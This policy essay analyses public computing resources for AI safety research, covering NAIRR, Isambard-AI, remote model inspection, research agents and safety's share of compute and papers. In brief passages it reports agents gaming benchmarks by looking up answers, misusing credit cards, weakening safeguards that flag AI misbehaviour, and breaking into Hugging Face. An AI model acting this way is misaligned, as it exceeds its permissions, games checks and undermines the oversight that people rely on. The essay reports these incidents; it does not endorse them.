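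Britain's two main public AI machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge, belong to its AI Research Resource. The recent calls for large blocks of time on Isambard-AI did not name safety as a priority, though alignment researchers can still apply through the smaller general route. One simple change would be to offer every Alignment Project grantee a block of time on one of these machines. Reviewers have already judged their research, so the operators would only need to check that the experiments can run.

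A reservation of that kind would need a rule for unused hours. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) reports interviews with seven organisations involved in British research computing, including the government division responsible for the AI Research Resource. The interviewers asked about users who overstate how long their jobs will take or split them up to get through the queue faster. One operator, DiRAC, which serves physicists and cosmologists, reviews projects that leave too much of their time unused. A safety reservation could work similarly, with unclaimed hours going to other users at the end of each month. Other users would then lose no computing time when few safety researchers applied. The operators would also learn how much compute safety researchers can use, which NAIRR's records don't show.

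### A public service for looking inside models

The US National Deep Inference Fabric favours safety research through the tool it offers, although it has no rule about what researchers study. Antypas describes the Fabric as a way for scientists to "probe and alter internals of trillion-parameter AI models". Northeastern University in Boston leads the project. It uses DeltaAI, a cluster in Illinois with 456 H100 chips that is also available through NAIRR.

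The service keeps copies of open models running on the cluster. A researcher writes a short program on an ordinary laptop that specifies a model, its input text, and the internal values to record or change. The service runs the program and sends back the results. To study how a model handles false statements, for example, the researcher could give it a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, and record the values at one layer for each sentence. If a pattern in those values separates the two sets, the researcher can remove it from the model's calculation and see whether the answers change.

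Research groups need much less hardware if they share one copy of a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Ten groups that each ran their own copy would need 250 chips, most of which would sit idle while people wrote code or examined results. With one shared copy they need 25, although they may have to wait their turn. Those 25 chips are about 5% of DeltaAI.

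The service is promising for steering, but evidence of its effects is hard to find. NSF's two-year review describes its uses in the future tense and gives no number of users or papers. Even a long list of papers wouldn't show that the service had steered researchers toward safety, because interpretability was already the largest subject among safety papers at leading conferences and was growing quickly. Researchers who would otherwise have studied smaller models on their own chips may have used the service to study larger ones.

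Its operators could collect better evidence than most facilities can. They can see who submits experiments, on which models and how often, so they could check how many users had never published on interpretability before their first request. They also add models one at a time. If papers on a model's internals increase soon after the service adds it, compared with papers on similar open models that the service doesn't offer, the service has probably contributed to the increase.

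The Deep Inference Fabric also shows a weakness in counting projects. It would be one of more than 800 entries in a list of NAIRR's awards, counted the same as a single professor's experiment, even if hundreds of people used it. Counting each project's users or GPU-hours instead might give safety research a much larger share.

### Dependence on donated resources

NAIRR relies heavily on companies. UIDP, an association of universities and businesses, puts NSF's investment in the pilot at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. Red Hat Research Quarterly puts the private contributions at about $100 million but doesn't specify the period. Industry is the larger contributor by both figures, though the $30 million probably excludes the cost of existing public supercomputers. The companies may also have valued their contributions at list prices, which would exceed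 the actual cost.

Critics of this arrangement worry that it strengthens the donors. A student who learns to use one company's cloud with free credits is likely to stay with it after the credits run out. A company that offers its own models gets experienced researchers to test and write about them. If universities come to depend on donations, their researchers may hesitate to study questions that embarrass the donors, which is a particular concern for safety research.

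Donors can also decide what their gifts are for. NSF's list of contributions includes up to $1 million in credits from OpenAI for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its model Claude. Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud credits and Nvidia gave $30 million in overall support, mostly computing on its own cloud, for much broader use. OpenAI's credits, perhaps 1% of the private contributions, are in effect a small allocation for safety created by a company. They can be used only for access to models that OpenAI chooses to offer, which suits tests of behaviour better than interpretability research.

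Some partnerships bring academics closer to a donor's own products. The AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* lists projects selected for collaboration with IBM and the alliance on open-source models and tools. One, at Boston University, aims at "interpreting and improving" models that handle both text and images. Others work on directing requests efficiently within vLLM, a program for running language models, or on making better use of memory. These are useful engineering projects, and most count as capabilities research.

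Companies also take part in allocation. According to Dahan and colleagues, reviewers first assess each proposal, then a committee with a representative of every resource provider matches the successful ones to machines and services. An applicant who hopes to expose a flaw in a donor's model might not want the donor to read the plan in advance. NAIRR lets people who request only government-funded resources ask to stay hidden from the other partners. This works for someone testing an open model on a university cluster, but not for someone who needs credits for the donor's own model, where the conflict of interest is greatest.

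Donated computing can also become unavailable. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". The companies may just have handed out everything they had promised, but an applicant who had planned a project around Nvidia's cloud would still have had to find another machine.

NSF replies that the partnership works better than a purely public programme would. Antypas, who directs NSF's advanced computing office, reported that the partnership had produced a "much richer array of resources and expertise" and that researchers were using 80% of what partners had contributed. Much of the work does run on public machines. In April 2025, 266 projects had resources from government agencies and 172 had resources from industry, with some projects in both groups.

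Other supporters disagree with the critics and think the companies would gain more power without NAIRR. *Now More Than Ever* warns that AI resources will keep concentrating in a few companies without public programmes such as NAIRR. Academics without access to it may have to buy credits from those companies or work for them, and either choice strengthens the companies. NAIRR also requires users to make their results public, so a donor can't keep an unwelcome finding to itself.

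Supporters are right that NAIRR leaves academics less dependent on companies than they would be without it. But critics can point to a better alternative, in which the government buys more of the chips itself, as Britain did with Isambard-AI. Britain's Alignment Project has still taken company money. According to the grants website Granted AI, OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the £27 million total, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also gave support.

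The case for independence in safety research depends on whether a project needs access to closed models. A government can buy chips and run any open model on them without asking permission, but only the developer of a closed model can provide access to it. Researchers who evaluate closed models will therefore depend on developers however much public compute exists. A donor with no contractual obligation could withdraw its credits if the results became awkward. A contract could reduce this risk by guaranteeing access for the length of a project and ruling out any veto over what researchers publish.

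## Which safety research is limited by compute, and which by people or model access

Reserving compute for safety research helps only the projects that are limited by compute. Published costs suggest that most individual interpretability studies would fit within the smaller allocations that public facilities already offer. Testing AI agents can be expensive, but much of the bill is fees to the companies that run the models, which a grant of GPU-hours can't cover. Projects that retrain big models or build interpretability tools for other researchers have the greatest need for a large cluster.

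### Interpretability

Many interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into features a person may be able to understand. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A sparse autoencoder describes this list using a few dozen features out of, say, 65,000, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Researchers train it to make

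|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

as small as possible, where x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one and λ sets the penalty for each extra feature. If this works, one feature may be active mostly on medical text and another mostly on flattery.

Before training the autoencoder, researchers have to run the model over a large amount of text and record its activity. Suppose each list has 2,304 numbers, as in one small open model, and each number takes up two bytes. Recording a single layer for 1.5 billion tokens would then need

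1.5 billion × 2,304 × 2 bytes = 6.9 terabytes.

Testing the finished autoencoder takes more compute. In one common test, a language model guesses what a feature means, and a second model uses the guess to predict when the feature will be active.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used about 12 GPU-hours to train each of 16 autoencoders, and 500 to 650 in total to run a standard set of tests on 232 snapshots saved during training. The whole project used two or three times as much compute as this training and testing combined. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) covers models with up to 72 billion parameters but took only 180 to 220 GPU-hours, plus about $300 in fees for a commercial model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which studies tools that imitate one step of a model's calculation, reports 1,000 to 1,200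 GPU-hours, not counting exploratory runs.

These studies used different generations of chip, so their GPU-hours are not strictly comparable. But a group with four GPUs could use 1,200 GPU-hours in under two weeks, and the general route to Isambard-AI offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours. Researchers doing this kind of work would probably welcome a larger allocation but not need one.

Building tools for the whole field takes far more compute. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of autoencoders and similar tools for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that producing the set required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Its first such release, in 2024, used over a fifth of the compute that had trained GPT-3, a large language model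 from 2020. That would be very roughly 60,000 GPU-hours on today's chips.

Tools that follow a feature across several layers need the most compute. With the simplest method, the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of layers, so going from four layers to eight quadruples the work. McDougall and colleagues wrote software that made the number of calculations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and split each tool across many chips. A public facility that wanted to build similar tools for larger open models would therefore need skilled engineers as well as a lot of compute. Every later user could then use the tools without repeating the work.

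Chanin found that some of the standard tests are bad, a problem that more compute would only partly solve. Two of the tests gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they had trained. On several others, the random seed used in training determined which of four similar designs scored best. With more compute, researchers could repeat each comparison enough times to average out the randomness, but somebody would still have to invent tests that measure the right thing.

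### Evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. After each step it reads the record of everything so far and decides what to do next. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, a 50-step task requires the model to read

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens.

A 100-step task requires a model to process about five million tokens, and doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Developers can reduce the compute needed by saving calculations from earlier steps, but long tasks still require a lot of it.

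Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or just under $2 a run. Using data from that project, Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the median cost of testing one agent across the benchmarks at about $800. The most expensive single test cost $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a set of software tasks costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and that a team developing an agent may need dozens of passes.

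Safety evaluations can need many more runs than ordinary ones because the behaviour of interest may be rare. If an agent does something dangerous in a fraction p of attempts, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is about

n = 3 / p.

Finding behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts takes 300 attempts. In Ndzomga's data, one attempt at a typical software task cost a median of $3.26, so 300 would cost about $1,000, or $9,600 with the most expensive agent, at $32 an attempt. Finding behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would cost ten times as much.

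Some of the best ways to save money on testing agents don't suit safety evaluations. Ndzomga found that testing agents only on tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier attempts had solved cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and still ranked the agents in nearly the right order. The method works because a task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, doesn't help rank them. But predictions of the agents' actual scores became much less accurate when the set of agents changed. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often it misbehaves, and the tasks where it almost never does may be the most important ones. *EarlyEval* describes predicting how a run will end and stopping it early, which could miss a dangerous action near the end.

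People's time is often scarce too. Kapoor and Stroebl's software cut the time needed for an evaluation from weeks to hours by running it on hundreds of virtual machines at once. It also removed common bugs. Their runs produced 2.5 billion tokens of logs. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 60 working years to read them, so Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to search for odd behaviour. They found agents looking up the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and misusing credit cards while booking flights.

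### Alignment training

In alignment training, researchers change a model as well as study it. In the simplest version, researchers collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In a third approach, researchers remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making pathogens, from the training text, which requires training a new model from scratch.

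Generating a token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, and training on a token takes about six. The table applies these rules of thumb to three invented experiments, at an assumed speed of 300 trillion useful operations a second per chip, about 30% of an H100's maximum.

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 70 billion | 10 million | 4 |
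| Reinforcement learning | 70 billion | 1 billion | 520 |
| Training from scratch on filtered text | 7 billion | 500 billion | 19,000 |

The figure for reinforcement learning is probably too low, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, and scoring the answers also takes compute. Researchers also have to repeat runs. Comparing four training methods with five runs each would take over 10,000 GPU-hours, which is more than researchers can get through the general route to Isambard-AI. For the filtered-text experiment, they would need a second model, trained on unfiltered text, to measure the effect of filtering.

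Too little memory can rule out an experiment no matter how long researchers are willing to wait. A 70-billion-parameter model can run on two 80-gigabyte chips. Retraining all of it with standard methods takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, so it needs at least 14 of those chips. The typical academic group has about four, which is too few to retrain the model this way.

Researchers can often get around this by leaving the model unchanged and training a small add-on. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that training one for a model with 70 to 72 billion parameters took 27 to 45 GPU-hours (nine to 15 hours on three GPUs). That add-on lets the model describe its own internal activity, but others change how a model behaves. Add-ons are a good way to test an idea with little compute, but they are less useful for finding out what happens when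 a company retrains the whole model. Research on that question therefore has a strong claim to a large public compute allocation.

### Theory, salaries and mentors

Theoretical safety research has needed hardly any compute. Someone trying to prove that a weak supervisor can reliably check a stronger system's work needs a salary, time to think and colleagues who can spot mistakes. Free GPU-hours would not attract such a researcher.

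AI systems that can do mathematics are starting to change this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. A theorist could use a system like that to test many conjectures, which takes compute. The theorist would still have to choose theorems that are informative about real AI systems, and a proof doesn't help with that choice. Checking the results also takes time. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

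The support offered by the UK's Alignment Project suggests what its organisers think researchers lack. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists typical funding of £50,000 to £1 million per project, along with cloud credits and help from experts. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned adviser. The guidance also invites researchers who have never considered alignment before. Without an adviser, a newcomer could easily use free compute to repeat an experiment that somebody has already done.

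Even a generous grant can leave a small organisation short of cash at first. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, so a new non-profit would have to cover the first month's salaries itself. Neither NAIRR nor the larger route to Isambard-AI pays for staff, so applicants to public clusters generally need another source of funding for salaries.

Money for people seems to be scarce too, since the Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted teams. The wider field worries more about talent than about compute, but safety researchers may not, so a facility planning an allocation could ask its applicants whether they would prefer more GPU-hours, an engineer for six months or another year's salary.

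### What open-weight models allow

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download. Researchers can record what happens inside it, change parts of it, retrain it and keep the same version for as long as they like. Keeping the same version matters for repeating experiments, because a company can update or withdraw a model that it runs on its own machines. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that companies provide clear version labels and stable models, partly for this reason.

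Most developers who release a model's weights don't release the full training data, so a researcher who finds that a model flatters its users may not be able to tell whether it learned this from text on the internet or from people's ratings of its answers. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would help, but developers often don't release those either. Downloaded weights also come without the filters and monitoring used in a commercial product, and without records of how people use it.

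Studying an open model does not directly show what happens inside a closed one. A method that finds a pattern accompanying deception in a 27-billion-parameter open model may fail on a frontier model with different training, and only someone with access to the frontier model's internals can check.

### The case for structured access

In 2022, before ChatGPT, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that NAIRR should provide access to existing models as well as compute and data. They expected companies to become less willing to let people download their best models, partly to make money from them and partly to prevent misuse. They wanted NAIRR to build a service for structured access, which would let researchers use or inspect a model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy. Researchers could spend their compute budgets on the service, and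 NAIRR would find ways to persuade companies, universities and government agencies to make their models available.

Anderljung and colleagues' strongest argument was that some safety research costs far less than training a large model. Training PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, cost an estimated $9 million to $17 million, while a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of compute. OpenAI charged $120 to retrain GPT-3 on a million tokens, and its own study on making the model less toxic used fewer tokens than that. Anderljung and colleagues calculated that the money needed to train one large model could give each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States $500, probably more than five times what the bias study needed.

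GovAI, the research organisation that published the essay, also sent the proposal to NAIRR's planners. It added that researchers who wanted larger amounts of compute should go through extra review, to reduce the risks from models trained on NAIRR. GovAI (2023) then made a similar case in Britain, saying that if the aim was for academics to scrutinise frontier models, giving them access to the models might be a more direct way to do it than a national computer.

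Anderljung and colleagues recognised that it would be hard to get the companies to take part. They suggested paying them, protecting their intellectual property with good security, and starting with models built by academics. They also suggested that the government could require access to some of its own high-stakes models. For private companies they proposed incentives, so a company could still refuse access to whatever it least wanted people to examine.

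Safety researchers raised other objections when the forum user apc shared *Sharing powerful AI models*, a related essay by Shevlane. One reader replied that good research tools are hard to build and that companies may not want to share them, especially since a public version takes extra work. Another pointed out that monitoring how people use a service could take a lot of labour, and that someone with a prohibited purpose would try to hide it. Detecting a hidden purpose is particularly difficult in safety research, because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends much the same requests as an attacker.

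Part of the 2022 case now looks weaker. Companies have continued to release some capable models for download, including Gemma 3, so researchers can study the internals of large models without a special service. Ordinary access to closed models is also easier. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to the most advanced models in ChatGPT, though its stated aim is to speed up science in general. Research on existing models is also no longer always cheap. The $500 that Anderljung and colleagues imagined for each student is less than the median cost of testing an agent across Ndzomga's benchmarks.

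The case for deeper access is stronger now that the National Deep Inference Fabric has shown that researchers can inspect a model remotely, as Anderljung and colleagues had said was possible. But it does this only for open models. Extending it to closed models would require developers to let outsiders read internal values that could help a competitor copy the model. Mozilla recommends a programme in which someone independent of the company would handle researchers' access. That would also reduce the conflict of interest when NAIRR's donors help allocate their own resources.

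A public body could start with a few projects that can't use open models, such as checking whether a published method for detecting deception works on a frontier model. The developer could run the code on its own machines and return only the results that both sides had agreed in advance to share. This would need contracts, secure software and a few trusted reviewers, but relatively little public compute.

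### When compute buys research labour

Research agents let groups substitute compute for people, although the two have so far looked like separate constraints. A group with money for compute can have agents write code, run experiments and look for bugs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how far this has gone inside the company. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

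The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but an outside group paying list prices would spend over $500,000 a year to give one researcher the median amount for 220 working days. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $2,400 would pay for 960 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the whole transcoder study used. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that spending at these prices has been growing very quickly, so the figures will soon be out of date.

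Optimistically, public compute could multiply the work a small safety workforce can do by running AI agents. Agents can write the software for an evaluation, monitor an alignment-training run overnight and search logs that no person has time to read. They could also make it easier to change fields, since a physicist moving into interpretability would not have to learn all the engineering first. The transcoder researchers already used an AI assistant to write and review code, and inspected parts of it themselves.

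If labour becomes cheap, experiments may become the bottleneck, which would make reserved compute more valuable. There is a hint of this in OpenAI's survey of 101 people, where the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using the best agents. Taken literally, losing 30% of the compute would hurt about as much as losing 40% of the people. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers surveyed had far more compute than academics have, so a university group might give up a larger share of its compute than of its headcount.

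On a pessimistic reading, the same agents will speed up capabilities research at least as much. They do best where a program can check the result, and many capabilities projects have a clear target, such as training a model to the same score in less time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment, and that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals, which would include studying whether a model is honest.

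A simple calculation shows how this could affect the safety share. Suppose agents do part of a project ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. If they can do a fraction f of the work, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/10).

The factor is 1.8 for safety research if f is 50%, and 2.7 for all other AI research if f is 70%. A safety share of 5% would then fall to 3.4%, even though researchers would be producing almost twice as much safety research as before. These fractions are invented, and some safety research, such as looking for prompts that break a chatbot's restrictions, also has a clear target.

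Chanin's results show why a clear but wrong target can be dangerous. An agent told to raise an autoencoder's score on one of the two bad tests might learn to stop training early. People who used OpenAI's agents complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop", so someone has to check the agents' work. Checking matters even more in safety research. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

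OpenAI's records also show that managers can direct extra effort to safety. Contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, staff transfers into safety work, and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents may have helped these people do more, but the move towards safety came from staffing decisions. Even so, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

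Both readings could be right, because they concern different comparisons. Capabilities researchers at the largest companies will have agents whatever a public facility does. Giving agents to safety groups that can't afford them would therefore raise safety's share of research above what it would have been without them, even if that share still fell over time. Giving agents to every academic on equal terms would lack that advantage, and could help capabilities research more than safety research.

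It is hard to judge from company reports how much a facility should spend on agents compared with people and experiments. METR (2026) warns that most tests of AI research ability have no human baseline, or only one at a fixed number of hours, and that the test problems often differ from frontier research. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR's alternative converts the costs of agents, experiments and human labour into dollars and measures how much improvement each dollar buys. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where agents did well on small budgets but fell behind people on larger ones. A public facility could run the same comparison on a safety task, such as finding a hidden trigger in a model, before deciding how much of its allocation to let agents use.

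## How much a dedicated allocation could change the balance with capabilities research

A dedicated allocation for safety would be tiny compared with the compute AI companies use for research. It could have a much larger effect on the balance between safety and capabilities papers, because most papers need little compute and companies publish only part of their work. Both effects depend heavily on additionality (how much of the supported research would not have happened otherwise), which nobody has measured for AI compute.

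### What companies and governments spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

The EU has the largest public plan. It intends to build seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, that is about $35 billion, less than 5% of what the four companies expect to spend in one year. The centres will also take more than a year to build.

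Programmes closer to safety research are far smaller. NAIRR's new Operations Center gets $7 million a year. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the Alignment Project's total at £27 million, including £12 million that new partners helped to add after its launch. At $1.35 to the pound, that is about $36 million, the amount the four companies plan to spend every 26 minutes.

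Even a small share of a large programme could exceed a smaller programme's entire budget. If the EU reserved 5% of its €30 billion for safety, that would be €1.5 billion, about 47 times the Alignment Project's funding.

### From capital spending to research compute

Comparisons with capital spending exaggerate the gap, because much of that money doesn't fund research experiments. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of it goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million of those were running.

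Many of the chips in operation are not used for frontier AI. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include companies using Google's own models. Meta uses a large part of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements people see. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. With Meta and SpaceXAI, the total was about 6.1 million. If each of the 5,448 chips in Britain's Isambard-AI counts as one H100, the whole machine has about 0.3% of OpenAI's compute and less than 0.1% of the five developers' total.

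Developers also use a lot of compute to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year, and cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute, up from about $5 billion in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that also goes to R&D, its research compute will cost about $25 billion.

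Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, but its sales have grown quickly since then. If we assume half of the current spending goes to R&D, that is about $20 billion a year.

Estimates of how much of this compute goes to safety are rare. Anthropic published a breakdown of its own compute in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. This estimate covers one company for one week, so it may not be typical even of Anthropic. Six percent of $20 billion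 a year would be about $1.2 billion for safety, more than 30 times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

Such figures may become easier to check. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can count chips and hours more easily than ideas, but it is harder to decide which hours count as safety research.

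### What it takes to move the paper count

ICLR and ICML accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, and 999 of them, or 8.3%, were about safety on the narrow definition used in the three-conference count. Suppose a dedicated allocation raised the number of safety papers by 10%, as NIH's targeted calls seem to have done for their subjects. If newcomers to AI wrote the 100 additional papers, the safety share would rise to

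1,099 / 12,079 = 9.1%.

If AI researchers switched from other subjects to write them, the total would stay the same and the share would reach 9.2%.

A rise of 0.8 percentage points is small compared with recent growth. The share rose by about 2.2 points between 2025 and 2026 with no large public allocation for safety, so the programme would add about as much as four months of growth at that rate. An evaluator who looked only at the conference totals would probably miss the programme's effect.

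A funder might prefer to start from a target. If N is the number of papers, S the number on safety and t the target share, then the number of papers needed is

tN − S, if researchers convert papers from other subjects, and

(tN − S) / (1 − t), if newcomers add them.

Reaching 10% takes 199 converted papers or 221 added by newcomers. The second number is higher because each added paper also increases the total. Both numbers would be higher for a full year that included NeurIPS.

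This would take a modest amount of compute. If each paper needs 10,000 GPU-hours, the most that Isambard-AI's general route offers, 221 papers need 2.2 million. Many interpretability studies use far less, while a careful comparison of alignment-training methods can use more. If half of the supported papers would have been written without the allocation, the facility has to support 442 papers, which takes 4.4 million GPU-hours. A tenth of Isambard-AI provides about 4.8 million a year, worth $12 million at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour.

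So a tenth of one British supercomputer would provide enough computing time to raise safety's share of papers at these conferences from 8.3% to 10%, but it would not supply the researchers. The 442 projects equal 44% of the number of safety papers accepted in 2026, and each needs a paid researcher with a question to study and enough experience to get a paper through review.

### What it would cost to equip researchers like OpenAI's

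Researchers who rely heavily on AI agents need a different budget. OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, so 1,000 researchers would use $600 million. We assume that each researcher produces one conference paper a year, and that papers that would not otherwise exist add to the total without displacing others.

| Additionality | Additional safety papers | New safety share | Cost per additional paper |
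|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 10.2% | $2.4 million |
| 50% | 500 | 12.0% | $1.2 million |
| 75% | 750 | 13.7% | $0.8 million |
| 100% | 1,000 | 15.4% | $0.6 million |

At 25% additionality, the programme would support 750 papers that researchers would have written anyway, which is three quarters of the safety papers these conferences already accept. This is a real danger because a programme this large would have room for nearly everyone already in the field. At 100% additionality, it would have to find about as many new safety researchers as there were safety papers in 2026.

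The cost of AI per researcher is even more uncertain than additionality. In mid-August the median at OpenAI was just over $600 a day (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, the programme would cost $150 million a year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top researchers use up to $23,000 a day, which would cost $5.75 billion a year for 1,000 people. A university could pay less than list prices if it negotiated a discount or ran open models on public chips.

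The table also assumes that a researcher with $600,000 of AI writes no more papers than one without it. If agents doubled each researcher's output, the cost per additional paper would halve. Agents might instead let researchers run larger and better experiments without writing more papers, in which case the cost per additional paper would understate the programme's value.

Epoch AI puts the pay of an AI postdoc at around $50,000 a year, so one researcher's AI budget would cover the salaries of 12 postdocs, or perhaps six once universities add benefits and overheads. For a group that lacks people, hiring will often be the better use of the money.

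### The same programme measured in compute

The picture changes when the unit is compute. Add the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, and suppose that OpenAI also gives 6% of its research compute to safety. The two companies then use $45 billion of R&D compute a year, of which $2.7 billion is for safety. A tenth of Isambard-AI would raise the safety share of this compute from 6.00% to

2.712 / 45.012 = 6.03%.

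The $600 million programme would raise it to 7.2%. Including the other frontier developers would make both effects smaller.

The $12 million allocation could therefore raise the safety share of conference papers by 1.7 points while barely changing the safety share of compute. Both results are correct, but the paper count gives a hypothetical student's 10,000-GPU-hour project the same weight as a company project that used a thousand times as much compute, and it omits research that companies don't publish. The compute figure gives almost no weight to a study that uses little compute, even if its findings turn out to be important.

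A change in how companies use their own compute would affect that measure much more. Moving one percentage point of the two companies' R&D compute to safety would shift $450 million a year, nearly 40 times the value of the reserved tenth of Isambard-AI. The think tank IFP proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks. Once a company passed a set threshold, the government would reward it for moving resources from that research to safer research or to wider use of existing AI.

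### When safety research also improves capabilities

All these calculations treat safety and capabilities research as separate, but Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general ability and training compute. They proposed limiting "safety research" to goals that researchers can empirically separate from general progress.

Their data come from chat models more than two years old, and benchmarks have changed since, but the classification problem remains. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, apply a similar idea to company compute. They count a workload as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. In their hypothetical company, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D and 4% to other R&D. Other R&D is thus about 6% of the R&D total, the same as Anthropic's figure for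 safety, but the match means little because the example's numbers are invented and the definitions differ.

This strict rule would reclassify some work that safety funders support. One of the Alignment Project's grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who study a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). They want to make the outcome of training easier to predict, which could help developers steer a model away from bad behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, a result that would be useful to a capabilities team too.

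Suppose that 30% of the 999 safety papers also improve capabilities. Under the strict rule, which doesn't count those as safety papers, the safety share in 2026 would be 5.8% instead of 8.3%. Suppose also that a dedicated allocation adds 221 safety papers. If 30% of the new papers also improve capabilities, the strict share rises to 7.0%. If all of them do, the strict share falls to 5.7%, even though the ordinary share rises to 10%.

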